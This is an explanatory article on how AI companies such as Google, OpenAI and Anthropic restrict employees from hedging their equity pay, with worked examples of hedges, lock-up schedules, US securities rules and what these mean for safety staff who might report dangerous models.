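# Bans on hedging employee equity at AI companies, and what they mean for safety staff and whistleblowers

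## How equity pay works and what a hedge would do

A hedging ban forbids a company's employees to offset the risk in the company shares they hold. Technology companies commonly pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or similar units in the employer, and its value rises and falls with the share price. An employee who wanted steadier wealth could take out a hedge, a second position with a bank or on an exchange that gains whenever the shares fall. AI companies commonly prohibit this.

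Safety staff at an AI company assess whether a model is dangerous and advise on delaying, restricting or stopping it. Their findings can delay a product or alarm investors, which can lower the price of shares they own themselves. A hedge would offset that loss, but the ban prevents them from using one. Some people regard the ban as an ordinary and sound rule against betting on one's employer to fail. Others think it biases safety decisions, and others think it is trivial compared with everything else that ties a person to a job. No public case shows a hedging ban stopping an employee from disclosing a danger, so the debate is mostly about incentives, which depend on the details of equity pay.

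### How employees come to own equity

Equity pay begins with a grant, a company's promise to give an employee a stated number of shares or units. They become hers in instalments, on a schedule called vesting, and she normally loses any that have not vested if she leaves or the company dismisses her. Many schedules begin with a "cliff", a minimum period of service before anything vests.

OpenAI has dropped its vesting cliff, the minimum time employees must work before their first shares vest. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity vesting requirement for employees* (2025), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the company cut the minimum from the industry's usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the requirement. xAI had made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's applications chief, reportedly told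 staff that the aim was to let new employees take risks without worrying about being let go before their first shares vested. This is one manager's opinion about ordinary risk-taking at work, not a measurement, but it is an admission from inside an AI company that the prospect of losing unvested equity can make people cautious.

The most common grant at large technology companies is the restricted stock unit, or RSU, a promise to give the employee one free share once certain conditions are met. Most RSUs at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, require both four years of service and a stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which cites the company's registration statement (the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public). Employees who had met the service requirement therefore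 could not receive those shares until Anthropic listed in November 2026.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in mid-2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At a share price of $83, exercising such an option yields $80.11 before tax. A 20% fall in the share price reduces that gain by about 21%, so the option behaves almost like the share itself. If the exercise price is $83, the same fall leaves nothing to gain from exercising the option. Two colleagues with equally large grants can therefore lose very different fractions of their equity's value from the same bad news, depending on when they joined.

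For years, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units instead of RSUs and options. Its investors held a claim on the profits of a for-profit subsidiary rather than ordinary shares, and the units gave staff a similar claim, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* describes. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 used another name, "Restricted Membership Units", and listed both service and performance conditions. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and left employees holding regular equity like everyone else, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. For hedging purposes, an OpenAI employee is now in much the same position as a shareholder in any other company.

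### How much money is at stake

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* puts the total for 2025 at about $6 billion, nearly half of projected revenue. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, uses the British subsidiary's accounts to report total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards, for an average of 110 people.

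Safety jobs also come with equity. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior role concerned with the risks of its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. If the person hired received only the company average in stock, that would be about $2.70 of equity for every dollar of salary, though the actual package may be quite different.

The best figures for Anthropic come from its registration statement. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 June 2026, by the company's own estimate of share value, the shares under outstanding employee options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of that, and the remaining $48.1 billion was still subject to conditions. These figures exclude RSUs. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but an average per employee would be misleading because early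 joiners hold far more than recent ones, and the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

How much an employee would want a hedge depends on how easily she can sell her equity. If she is free to sell all of it right away, she can get rid of her price risk by selling. OpenAI's shares do not trade on any exchange, and the company does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Its staff depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for someone to buy their shares.

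The best-known of these sales took place in October 2025. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, a limit that OpenAI had raised from $10 million at investors' request. Those 75 people received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, which leaves an average of at most $8.3 million for each of the others. Sellers had to meet a two-year requirement, which Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* calls a vesting period and The Decoder describes as the time employees had to hold their shares before selling. The Decoder's reading fits better, because OpenAI's equity was by then starting to vest after six months. On that reading, employees owned shares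 outright and bore the full risk of their price but could not yet sell them. Anyone with more than $30 million in eligible shares was in the same position with the excess.

OpenAI has since bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Anthropic ran its own tender in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share. In November it listed at $83, with a lock-up, a period after listing in which most existing holders may not sell freely. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An employee's 10,000 shares were therefore worth $143,300 less at the close than at the open.

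### The instruments

Several kinds of contract can offset the gains and losses on shares an employee holds. In a short sale, she borrows shares from a broker, sells them at today's price and agrees to buy the same number later to return to the broker. She gains a dollar per share for every dollar the price falls and loses a dollar for every dollar it rises. A forward contract has the same effect without borrowing. She agrees today to sell shares at a fixed price on a later date, and nothing changes hands until then.

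Options sold on a market or by a bank are contracts between investors. They are separate from the options an employer grants as pay, though they work on the same principle. A put gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call gives its buyer the right to buy a share at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a premium for either one, and the seller of a call must hand over the share at the strike if the buyer asks for it.

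Take one share, add a put with strike K, and sell a call with the same strike and the same expiry date. Write S for the share price on that date. The put is then worth K − S if the price is below K and nothing otherwise. The sold call costs the employee S − K if the price is above K and nothing otherwise. There are two cases to check:

- If S is below K, the package is worth S + (K − S) − 0 = K.
- If S is above K, it is worth S + 0 − (S − K) = K.

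If S equals K, both options expire worthless and the share is worth K. The employee therefore ends with K whatever the share price does. With a strike of $83, she ends with $83 if the shares double, and also if the company collapses, provided the seller of the put can pay. She may still own the share and vote it, but its price no longer affects her wealth. Economically, a full hedge is close to a sale with deferred payment.

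An employee who wants protection without giving up every gain can use a collar, which means buying a put and selling a call at a higher strike price. Suppose she buys a put at $75 and sells a call at $95 on a share now worth $83. The share and options together will be worth at least $75 and at most $95, so she can lose no more than $8 a share and gain no more than $12, before premiums. The money she receives for the call helps pay for the put, and this is much of a collar's appeal. She keeps a limited financial interest in the share price.

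These payoffs leave out practical difficulties, which are large for AI staff. A short seller has to post collateral, and more of it as the price rises. Someone who had agreed on the eve of Anthropic's listing to sell 10,000 shares forward at $83 would have faced a $285,000 loss on the contract when trading opened at $111.50. Her own shares would have gained the same amount, but if a lock-up covered them, she could not have sold them to raise the cash. Private companies have no listed options and no ready supply of shares to borrow. An OpenAI employee would need to find a private buyer willing to sign a forward, or short something related, such as shares in Microsoft, which kept a 27% stake in OpenAI after the restructuring. Shorting Microsoft would be a poor hedge, because its share price depends on a great deal besides OpenAI.

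### An illustration with 20,000 shares

A hypothetical employee holds 10,000 vested shares and 10,000 unvested ones. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public, each half is worth $830,000. This example ignores fees, interest and tax, as well as whether her employer would allow her to hedge.

If the price falls by 20%, to $66.40, she loses $16.60 a share on the vested half, or $166,000. Had she sold all 10,000 shares forward at $83, the contract would have gained $166,000 and offset the whole loss. Hedging only half of them would have cut the loss to $83,000. A full hedge also means giving up any gain. If the shares rise to $120 instead, she misses out on the $370,000 that her unhedged colleague makes.

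The unvested half is harder to hedge because she does not own it yet. Suppose she also sells these 10,000 shares forward at $83, and they will all vest by the settlement date if she is still employed. The table shows what this half brings her in each case.

| Share price at settlement | Stays, no hedge | Stays, hedged | Leaves, no hedge | Leaves, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $1,200,000 | $830,000 | $0 | owes $370,000 |
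| $66.40 | $664,000 | $830,000 | $0 | gains $166,000 |

As long as she stays, she receives $830,000 under the forward, whether the share price is $120 or $66.40. If she leaves, she forfeits her shares but the contract still applies, so she must buy 10,000 shares to deliver. At $120 they cost her $1.2 million and she receives $830,000, so she loses $370,000. At $66.40 they cost her $664,000 and she makes $166,000.

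The danger to the employee is the debt, which she could avoid by buying a put instead of the forward. If the price rose, she would lose only the premium. Employers object to the $166,000 gain, which the put would not remove, because it lets a former employee profit from the company doing badly. The incentive may also begin before she leaves. If she already expects to resign or be dismissed, the contract on her unvested shares works as a bet against the company while she still has access to its systems and secrets.

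The table also shows two separate risks. Price risk is the chance that equity she keeps loses value, and forfeiture risk is the chance that she loses the equity itself. At a share price of $66.40, leaving costs her $664,000 without the hedge. With the hedge, leaving takes her from $830,000 to $166,000, which is the same loss. At $120, leaving costs her $1.2 million with or without the hedge. The forward removes price risk for an employee who stays, but it doesn't reduce what she loses by leaving. Anyone arguing that hedging would free employees to speak has to account for this, because a person who fears dismissal for speaking is afraid of forfeiture, which no hedge on the share price covers.

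Both risks can occur together. An employee who warns publicly that a model is dangerous might push the price down and lose her job in the same week. If the price fell 20%, to $66.40, and she had hedged nothing, she would lose $166,000 on her vested shares and forfeit unvested shares still worth $664,000. A warning might not move the price by 20%, or at all, and an internal memo that only delays a release might have no visible effect on it. The size of the conflict depends on how the price responds, which nobody, including the employee, can know beforehand.

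*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic has begun to ask job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, writing anonymously on a workplace discussion site, recalled admitting that they would not be happy. The employee in the illustration would lose $1.66 million if the stock fell to zero, or half of that if she had hedged her vested shares. Most staff would only have to live with such a decision after someone else had made it. The next question is what changes when the employee who holds the shares must also say that the model is unsafe.

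## What the restrictions say at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who has to report that a model is unsafe can protect her own money beforehand only if her employer's terms allow it. Google forbids hedging outright. OpenAI, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, controls every share transfer and counts a hedge as a transfer. Anthropic relied on a similar control before it listed in November 2026, and the known terms since then mostly govern when and how staff may sell.

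### Google

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, are publicly traded, so a Google employee could easily arrange a hedge through an ordinary broker, but company rules forbid it. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* refers staff to a longer Insider Trading Policy, which includes "a prohibition on hedging Alphabet stock" and periodic blackout windows, when employees may not trade the stock at all. An earlier edition of the code also mentioned both restrictions.

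Blackouts are temporary, but the hedging ban applies all year, and the code does not make it depend on what the employee knows. A Google employee with no inside information (important facts about the company that the public does not have) can sell her vested shares when no blackout is in force, but she still may not buy a put on them.

Listed companies typically let most employees sell shares in the trading windows that follow earnings reports, as Mint noted in July 2026. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind can therefore end the price risk on her vested shares by selling them in the next window. The hedging ban matters mainly for her unvested shares, and for any vested shares she still holds when a trading blackout begins.

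The current code extends the warning about inside information to prediction markets, where people bet on whether some event will happen. Alphabet tells staff that such bets may be illegal, or may breach their duties to the company, even when no traditional securities are involved. A bet like this could work as a hedge. For example, if a market pays out when Google delays its next model beyond March, an employee who thinks a delay would lower the share price could bet on the delay, and her winnings would offset part of the loss on her shares.

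Alphabet's sentence on prediction-market bets covers people who use non-public information. A tester who has seen a model fail its safety evaluation clearly has such information. A colleague in an unrelated department may have none, in which case the sentence would not bar her from betting, though other rules might.

The code's one-line summary of the hedging ban also does not define hedging. A short sale of Alphabet shares would clearly count. Shorting a technology fund that holds a lot of Alphabet would offset some of the same risk without directly involving Alphabet stock, and a company could reasonably allow or prohibit it. The summary does not mention any exceptions, such as a procedure for getting a hedge approved, or specify whether the ban still applies to people after they leave.

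### How OpenAI's transfer restriction works as a hedging ban

OpenAI's terms have much the same effect, though they don't use the word "hedging". Under its July 2025 notice about unauthorised equity transactions, nobody may transfer any OpenAI equity, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior written consent (OpenAI, 2025). The company counts a pledge of the shares as a transfer and treats any transfer without consent as void.

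Suppose an OpenAI employee sells 1,000 of her shares forward. She has to transfer the shares to settle the contract, and OpenAI can refuse to allow the transfer. She and the buyer could instead agree to settle in cash. One of them would then pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the settlement date, and she would keep her shares.

A cash contract less obviously transfers equity, but OpenAI names "forward" contracts and "other forms of purported economic interests" among the transactions that violate its restrictions. That wording would probably also cover a put or a collar bought privately from a bank, since either one passes some of the gain or loss on the shares to someone else.

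The rule on pledges creates a second obstacle. A bank that sells an employee a private hedge needs collateral in case the share price rises and she cannot pay what she owes. The shares are the natural collateral, but she cannot pledge them without consent. She would have to offer other assets, and employees whose wealth is mostly OpenAI equity may not have enough.

OpenAI also warns that a violation may lead to "the invalidation of the underlying equity", which makes a secret hedge a bad gamble. For example, an employee with $500,000 of vested OpenAI shares might make a cash-settled forward contract on all of them at today's price, and the price might then fall by 20%.

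- Without the hedge, she has shares worth $400,000.
- With a hedge that OpenAI never discovers, she has $400,000 of shares and a $100,000 gain on the contract, or $500,000 in all.
- If OpenAI discovers the hedge and cancels the shares, she has only the $100,000 gain.

If the price falls as she feared, the hedge makes her $100,000 better off if it stays secret and $300,000 worse off if it does not, so on average it pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. If the price instead rises by 20% and OpenAI cancels her shares, she owes $100,000 and has no shares to set against the debt.

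These figures assume that OpenAI would carry out its threat and succeed. Its notice gives no example of a cancellation. The notice also states only the company's own position, mainly for outsiders whom a dealer might approach, and a court might disagree about a cash contract that transfers no shares. An employee deciding whether to hedge would still have to take the risk seriously, because she would find out whether OpenAI was right only after putting her equity at stake.

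The notice probably also makes it harder to find the private buyer that such a hedge needs. OpenAI tells prospective buyers that it will not recognise an unauthorised sale and that what they bought would have no economic value. Buyers who believe this will stay away or insist on a low price.

The restriction applies only to OpenAI's equity, so the notice does not cover a short sale of Microsoft shares, although that is a poor hedge.

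If OpenAI went public, which it does not plan to do before 2027, anyone with a brokerage account could then bet against its shares without the company's consent.

### Special purpose vehicles, tokens and the difficulty of policing them

Anthropic's terms as a private company resembled OpenAI's. In May 2026 it warned that its board had to approve any sale or transfer of its stock "or any interest in Anthropic stock", and that any transaction without approval was void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*. The warning covered both preferred stock, which start-up investors usually buy, and common stock, which employees usually receive, The Next Web reported. Axios described such restrictions as normal. Most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, and many also keep a right to buy the shares before an outsider can.

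OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to unauthorised trading in their shares. Much of it went through special purpose vehicles, or SPVs, which are companies set up to hold a single asset. An SPV acquires shares in an AI company, and outside investors buy stakes in the SPV. The AI company's list of shareholders shows the SPV but not its investors, so it doesn't change when they sell their stakes.

A dealer can also split a claim on the shares, or on an SPV that holds them, into digital tokens that investors trade among themselves. Other investors use forward contracts to buy shares from holders who are not yet allowed to transfer them.

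Some SPVs sign an agreement with an authorised shareholder, who keeps the shares and passes on the gains. Axios called this "nearly impossible for issuers to police", since the company's records still show the same shareholder with the same number of shares.

For an employee, selling this kind of exposure is a hedge. If an Anthropic employee promised an SPV the future proceeds of 1,000 shares in return for cash, she would remain the registered owner. If a safety scandal then halved the share price, the SPV's investors would bear the loss and she would keep the cash. A rule aimed at unauthorised dealers therefore also restricts staff who want to protect themselves against a fall in the share price.

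Anthropic had trouble identifying who was breaking its rules. It first named eight trading platforms. Two of the best known, Hiive and Forge, told Axios that they handled only company-approved transfers, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. Later that month Anthropic cut the list to four, removing Hiive among others, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it did not permit SPVs to acquire its stock, yet Axios found that many claimed to have access to it, including some with filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

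Anthropic is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law a transfer restriction that a company imposes after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if she agrees to it. An early holder whose original paperwork lacked the restriction may therefore be exempt, but this exemption would not cover a recent employee who accepted the restriction with her grant.

Axios expected Anthropic to do little to enforce its restrictions, because removing unauthorised holders would have been legally difficult and could have delayed the listing. It also reported that SpaceX was said to have many special-purpose vehicles among its shareholders and did not appear to object.

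This evidence is mostly about outside investors, so it doesn't show that employees can hedge freely. An outsider who breaks the rules risks the money he paid. An employee also risks her job and her unvested equity, and her employer could learn about a secret contract from a colleague or a dispute with the buyer. The number of employees who have hedged this way is unknown.

The authorised way for employees to reduce price risk was to sell shares in a tender offer, for which the company chose the date and the maximum amount. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes one open to current and former employees with at least a year at Anthropic.

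### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The shares include 147 million extra that the underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, had an option to buy.

A transfer restriction alone no longer prevents hedging, because an employee can now short Anthropic shares through a broker without transferring any of her own. To prevent this, a listed company needs a rule that mentions hedging, either in its insider trading policy or in the lock-up agreements that holders sign before the listing.

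Lock-up agreements in US listings usually ban hedging as well as sales. They bar short sales, options and swaps (contracts that exchange the gains and losses on a share for other payments). The underwriters want to prevent a large number of shares from being sold at once, and a bank that sells someone a hedge will often short the stock to protect itself, which pushes the price down just as a sale would.

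Anthropic's agreements probably ban staff from hedging too, but the published accounts do not confirm this. Financial Express and Bercea (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, both go through the lock-up terms in the prospectus, the document that describes the offer to investors, but neither mentions hedging. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. The list includes the equity plans and severance terms but no insider trading policy. US companies file that policy with their annual reports, so Anthropic's should become public in 2027 and could show whether its staff are barred from hedging.

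The limits on selling are much clearer. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a lawyer who works on such deals, contrasts Anthropic's lock-up with the standard one, which holds everyone for 180 days and then releases all the shares together. Anthropic's runs for up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and some of the largest shareholders, and it releases shares in stages. The column's author expects other technology companies to copy the design. Bercea gives these dates and maximum amounts from the final prospectus:

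| When holders may sell | Most shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the first trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | 303 million on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | 353 million on each date |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion, then further batches |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by 17 May 2027 | 3.0 billion, including the rest of the 180-day group |
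| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by 18 November 2027 | The last of the 365-day group |

The first release covered current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Mint, citing Business Insider, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and will be able to sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results since listing, early in 2027.

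It is less clear who may sell on the dates in between. Financial Express describes a single period up to early February for staff and certain other shareholders, which would give employees extra chances to sell. Mint describes only two chances for employees. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* links the December date to investors who own less than 0.5% of the company.

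Mint's version is consistent with the numbers. If 315 million shares are 10% of what employees, officers and the others in their group hold, the group has about 3.15 billion. Another 35% would be about 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion that the company will release after its annual results.

An employee with 10,000 vested shares could therefore sell 1,000 of them on the first day. She had to keep the other 9,000, which were worth $97.17 each at the close. By 26 November the price was just below $83, according to *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* (Bourgi, 2026). She had lost more than $127,500 on shares she was not yet allowed to sell.

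A loss like this can happen without any AI safety problem. When the shares fell on 20 November, Gulf News pointed to fears that insiders would sell and to a wider drop in technology stocks. Anthropic's staff will face many such falls for reasons they cannot influence, and if one of them reported a danger, it would add to the risk they already bear.

The seven co-founders must wait the longest to sell their shares. Together they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, for $1.96 billion. Bourgi estimates that each sold about 1.4% of their holding, which implies that each had roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. According to Financial Express, they may sell up to 29% of their locked-up shares from the first-quarter 2027 results or day 180, whichever comes first. Most of the rest must wait for the third-quarter results or day 365. Each $10 fall in the share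 price would reduce the value of a founder's holding by about $2.4 billion. Any hedging ban in the lock-up would therefore affect the founders most in dollar terms, and they also have the most say over whether Anthropic releases a model.

### Preset trading plans for most of the staff

After the two early chances to sell, most Anthropic employees will have to use a preset trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the SEC rule that provides for it. The employee sets a written schedule in advance of how many shares to sell, at what price and on which date, and she cannot change it at short notice.

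The Information had reported in July that Anthropic was considering this. Mint noted then that companies typically used such plans only for top executives and certain finance and legal staff. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that companies do not often impose them on a whole workforce. The stated aims are to reduce the risk of insider trading and let executives discuss sensitive business matters more openly with staff.

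Employees can set up a plan only during a five-day window around each quarterly earnings report. SEC rules then require them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic has extended the wait to 60 days for many employees.

Together these rules can delay a sale by nearly five months. Suppose an employee subject to the 60-day wait has no plan and decides, the day after a window closes, that she wants to sell. If the windows come every 91 days, she has to wait about 86 days for the next one and then another 60 days to sell anything, for a total of about 146 days. A Google employee who misses a trading window also has to wait for the next one, but she can sell as soon as it opens.

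An employee who already has a plan keeps selling on the dates she chose, whatever she learns at work in the meantime. If her plan sells 500 shares a month and she finds in March that a new model can help people make weapons, she will still sell 500 shares in April. She cannot sell 5,000 before she reports the problem because, as Greenip put it, "you cannot immediately go and change your stock sales plan".

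The plan steadily reduces how much Anthropic stock she owns, but it does not protect the shares still waiting to be sold. Of the 10,000 vested shares in the earlier example, 5,500 would remain after the two early releases. At $83 they would be worth $456,500, and their value would still rise and fall with the price until the plan sold them. The plan would not cover her unvested shares.

### SpaceX and the staff of xAI

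SpaceX's terms matter here because xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXAI. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. Most people who held shares before the listing could sell them in stages instead of waiting for the usual single release date, with some stages opening after earnings reports and others on fixed dates, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). No existing shareholder sold in the offering.

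Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, agreed not to sell shares for 366 days, until June 2027. Asianet Newsable says the lock-up has no early release, while Bourgi mentions exceptions. Musk has since written that he does not intend to sell any shares when the lock-up ends.

An xAI employee who held SpaceX shares before the listing would presumably be subject to the same staged lock-up as most holders, although the published descriptions do not cover xAI's staff separately. Those descriptions deal with sales, and it is unclear from them whether the lock-up also restricts hedging.

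### Who remains bound after leaving

Someone who wants to warn the public about a danger may resign first. Whether she can then sell or hedge her vested equity depends on whether the restriction applies to her as an employee or to the shares themselves.

| Company | What the known terms bar | How long | After the employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hedging Alphabet stock; trading during blackouts | Blackouts are periodic; the hedging ban has no stated end | The code's summary does not cover this |
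| OpenAI | Selling, pledging or hedging its equity without written consent | No end date | Still applies, because all OpenAI equity carries the restriction |
| Anthropic | Selling before each release date, and later outside a preset plan | Lock-up ends for most holders by 17 May 2027; no end date reported for the plan rule | Lock-up still applies; unclear for the plan rule |
| SpaceX | Selling before each release date | In stages for most holders; until June 2027 for Musk | Not reported for former staff |

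Anthropic's lock-up explicitly covers former employees and consultants, so leaving the company does not release them from it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has also created a class of stock for employees, Class E, which carries a vote on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Employees lose this stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. A safety researcher who moves to a rival laboratory therefore loses a vote under this rule, but no money.

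OpenAI's restriction lasts the longest of the four, because it stays with the equity until the company consents to a transfer. A former employee with vested shares must ask the company she may be about to criticise before selling or hedging them, even without the separate exit agreements that OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign. OpenAI's notice gives no end date, whereas Anthropic's lock-up would end by 17 May 2027 for an employee who left on the day the company listed.

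## The case for forbidding employees to hedge

Companies usually justify a hedging ban as a precaution against insider trading. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, encountered this justification when he was about to join Google DeepMind and wanted to hedge the Google stock in his pay. He discussed how to do it with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, in a dialogue they published there. When his contract later arrived, it listed the hedging ban among policies that "address the risks of insider trading", and Turner concluded that the ban probably ruled out most of his ideas.

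### Trading on what safety staff know

Safety staff often learn bad news early. A tester might find out on Monday that an unreleased model has failed a safety evaluation, while investors hear about it on Friday. Suppose she owns 2,000 shares worth $100 each, and on Tuesday she pays $6,000 for puts with a strike of $100. If the price drops to $85 on Friday, the puts cover her $30,000 loss, and the seller bears it instead. The seller would have charged more than $3 a share, or refused to sell, if he had known about the test. She makes no profit overall, but US insider trading law covers avoided losses as well as gains.

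The usual argument for banning all hedging, even though the law already forbids this trade, is that insider trading is hard to prove. An investigator would have to establish what the tester knew on Tuesday and whether it was important enough to affect the share price. At an AI company, where people hear about test results in meetings and chat channels all week, even an honest employee could misjudge how important a result is. To enforce a flat ban, the company only needs to know that she bought the puts. The ban also protects employees from the suspicion they would face if they hedged for ordinary reasons just before bad news.

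A commenter on the dialogue wrote that Google bars its staff from trading any options or other derivatives on its stock. If so, the rule also stops them from betting that the price will rise. Banning those bets makes sense as a way to prevent insider trading, but it does nothing to keep staff financially loyal.

But this argument applies equally to selling shares, which Google allows outside blackouts and which affects an employee's wealth in almost the same way as a full hedge. If blackouts are enough to stop employees from selling on inside information, they could also stop them from hedging on it.

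Turner also wanted to arrange his hedge before he started work, when he presumably knew little about Google that the public didn't. If he had never changed the hedge after that, it would not have used inside information. But he wanted it to cover any extra stock he earned and to end if he left, and increasing it later would have meant making new trades as an insider.

### What US law requires and what companies choose

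US securities law does not forbid ordinary employees to hedge. The main restriction at listed companies, section 16(c) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code), covers only directors, officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of the company's shares. Most safety staff are in none of these groups. The people it covers may not sell company shares they do not own. They generally have to deliver any shares they do own and sell within 20 days, so an officer cannot keep her own shares and sell borrowed ones instead.

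Even officers may hedge with options. SEC Rule 16c-4, reproduced in FindLaw's *Derivative securities*, exempts a "put equivalent position" (one that gains when the share price falls) as long as it covers no more shares than the person owns. An officer with 10,000 shares may buy puts on 10,000 shares but not on 15,000, because the extra 5,000 would be a bet against her own company. She must report the trade within two business days.

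Listed companies must also disclose their hedging policies. Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to mandate this, and the SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* added the requirement as Item 407(i) of Regulation S-K, the agency's list of required disclosures. The disclosure goes in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they elect directors. A company must say whom its policy covers and which kinds of hedge it specifically allows or forbids. If it has no policy, it must say so or state that it generally permits hedging. The SEC did not define "hedge", so each company decides whether, for example, a bet against a broad stock index counts.

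The SEC stressed that companies do not need to have a hedging policy at all. It nevertheless found, in samples of 100 companies from each group in 2017, that most large companies had one for their top executives:

| Companies sampled | Policy for top executives | Policy for directors | Policy for other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large companies) | 97% | 77% | 51% |
| S&P SmallCap 600 | 71% | 60% | 33% |
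| Emerging growth companies | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 7% | 6% | 1% |

All or almost all of these policies prohibited or restricted hedging. The figures in the last column may be too low, because companies did not yet have to disclose their policies for ordinary employees. An investors' association told the SEC that 84% of S&P 500 companies prohibited employees from hedging. A law firm reported the same figure for policies covering officers and directors, so the association may have been counting executives as employees. Either way, bans like Google's, which cover every employee, are common among large companies but not universal.

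Pressure from shareholders helps explain why bans are so common. In 2012, only 67% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a hedging policy for top executives. The SEC thought the later increase might partly reflect shareholder demand and partly companies preparing for the disclosure rule. Haynes Boone's *New SEC Rules Regarding Disclosure of Hedging Policies Are Now Effective* describes the views of two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. ISS regards hedging by insiders as a failure of risk oversight and may recommend voting against directors because of it. Glass Lewis favours strict bans.

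In December 2022, the SEC added another disclosure rule, Item 408(b). A listed company must now say whether it has an insider trading policy for its directors, officers and employees, and if not, why. It must file any such policy with its annual report, but the rule does not require the policy to mention hedging.

Most Anthropic employees will soon have to use preset trading plans, which carry a further restriction on hedging. Rule 10b5-1 gives an employee a defence against an accusation of insider trading if she had no inside information when she set up her plan, even if she learned something important before the shares were sold. She loses that defence if she makes or changes a hedge on the shares in the plan. Without this condition, she could wait for news and then use a second trade to cancel out a scheduled sale. The rule doesn't make the hedge itself illegal, but hedging removes the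 plan's main legal benefit.

A rule for private companies comes closest to legally requiring a ban on hedging by ordinary staff. When the SEC (2007) adopted Rule 12h-1(f), a private company with more than $10 million in assets and at least 500 option holders had to register those options and start publishing reports like a listed company. The rule exempts a company from this under certain conditions, one of which is that employees may not sell short their options or the shares they would receive by exercising them, or take a put equivalent position in either. The restriction ends once they exercise the options or the company has to start publishing reports.

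The SEC mainly wanted to prevent a market in employee options from developing. It had also proposed limiting transfers of the shares after exercise, but dropped this when commenters pointed out that private companies usually restrict those transfers themselves. A company that does not want the exemption can ignore its conditions. PolicyRisk, which tracks federal rules, reports that the SEC expects only 40 responses a year under the rule, so few companies seem to rely on it. OpenAI's restrictions cover all of its equity, which is much more than the exemption requires.

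### Paying for an incentive that a hedge removes

Most hedging bans are therefore a company's own choice, and the incentive argument explains why a company would want one even if nobody ever traded on inside information. Suppose an employee would accept either $80,000 in cash or $100,000 in shares, because shares are riskier. Her employer chooses shares, paying the extra $20,000 so that she will care about the company's success. If she then spends $2,000 on a full hedge, she has $98,000 and no risk, and the company has paid $20,000 for an incentive that no longer exists.

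Congress had a similar worry about executives. The Senate committee's report on Dodd-Frank, which the SEC quotes, describes executives using hedges to get around rules that make them hold stock long-term, so that they would be paid "even in the case that their firm does not perform".
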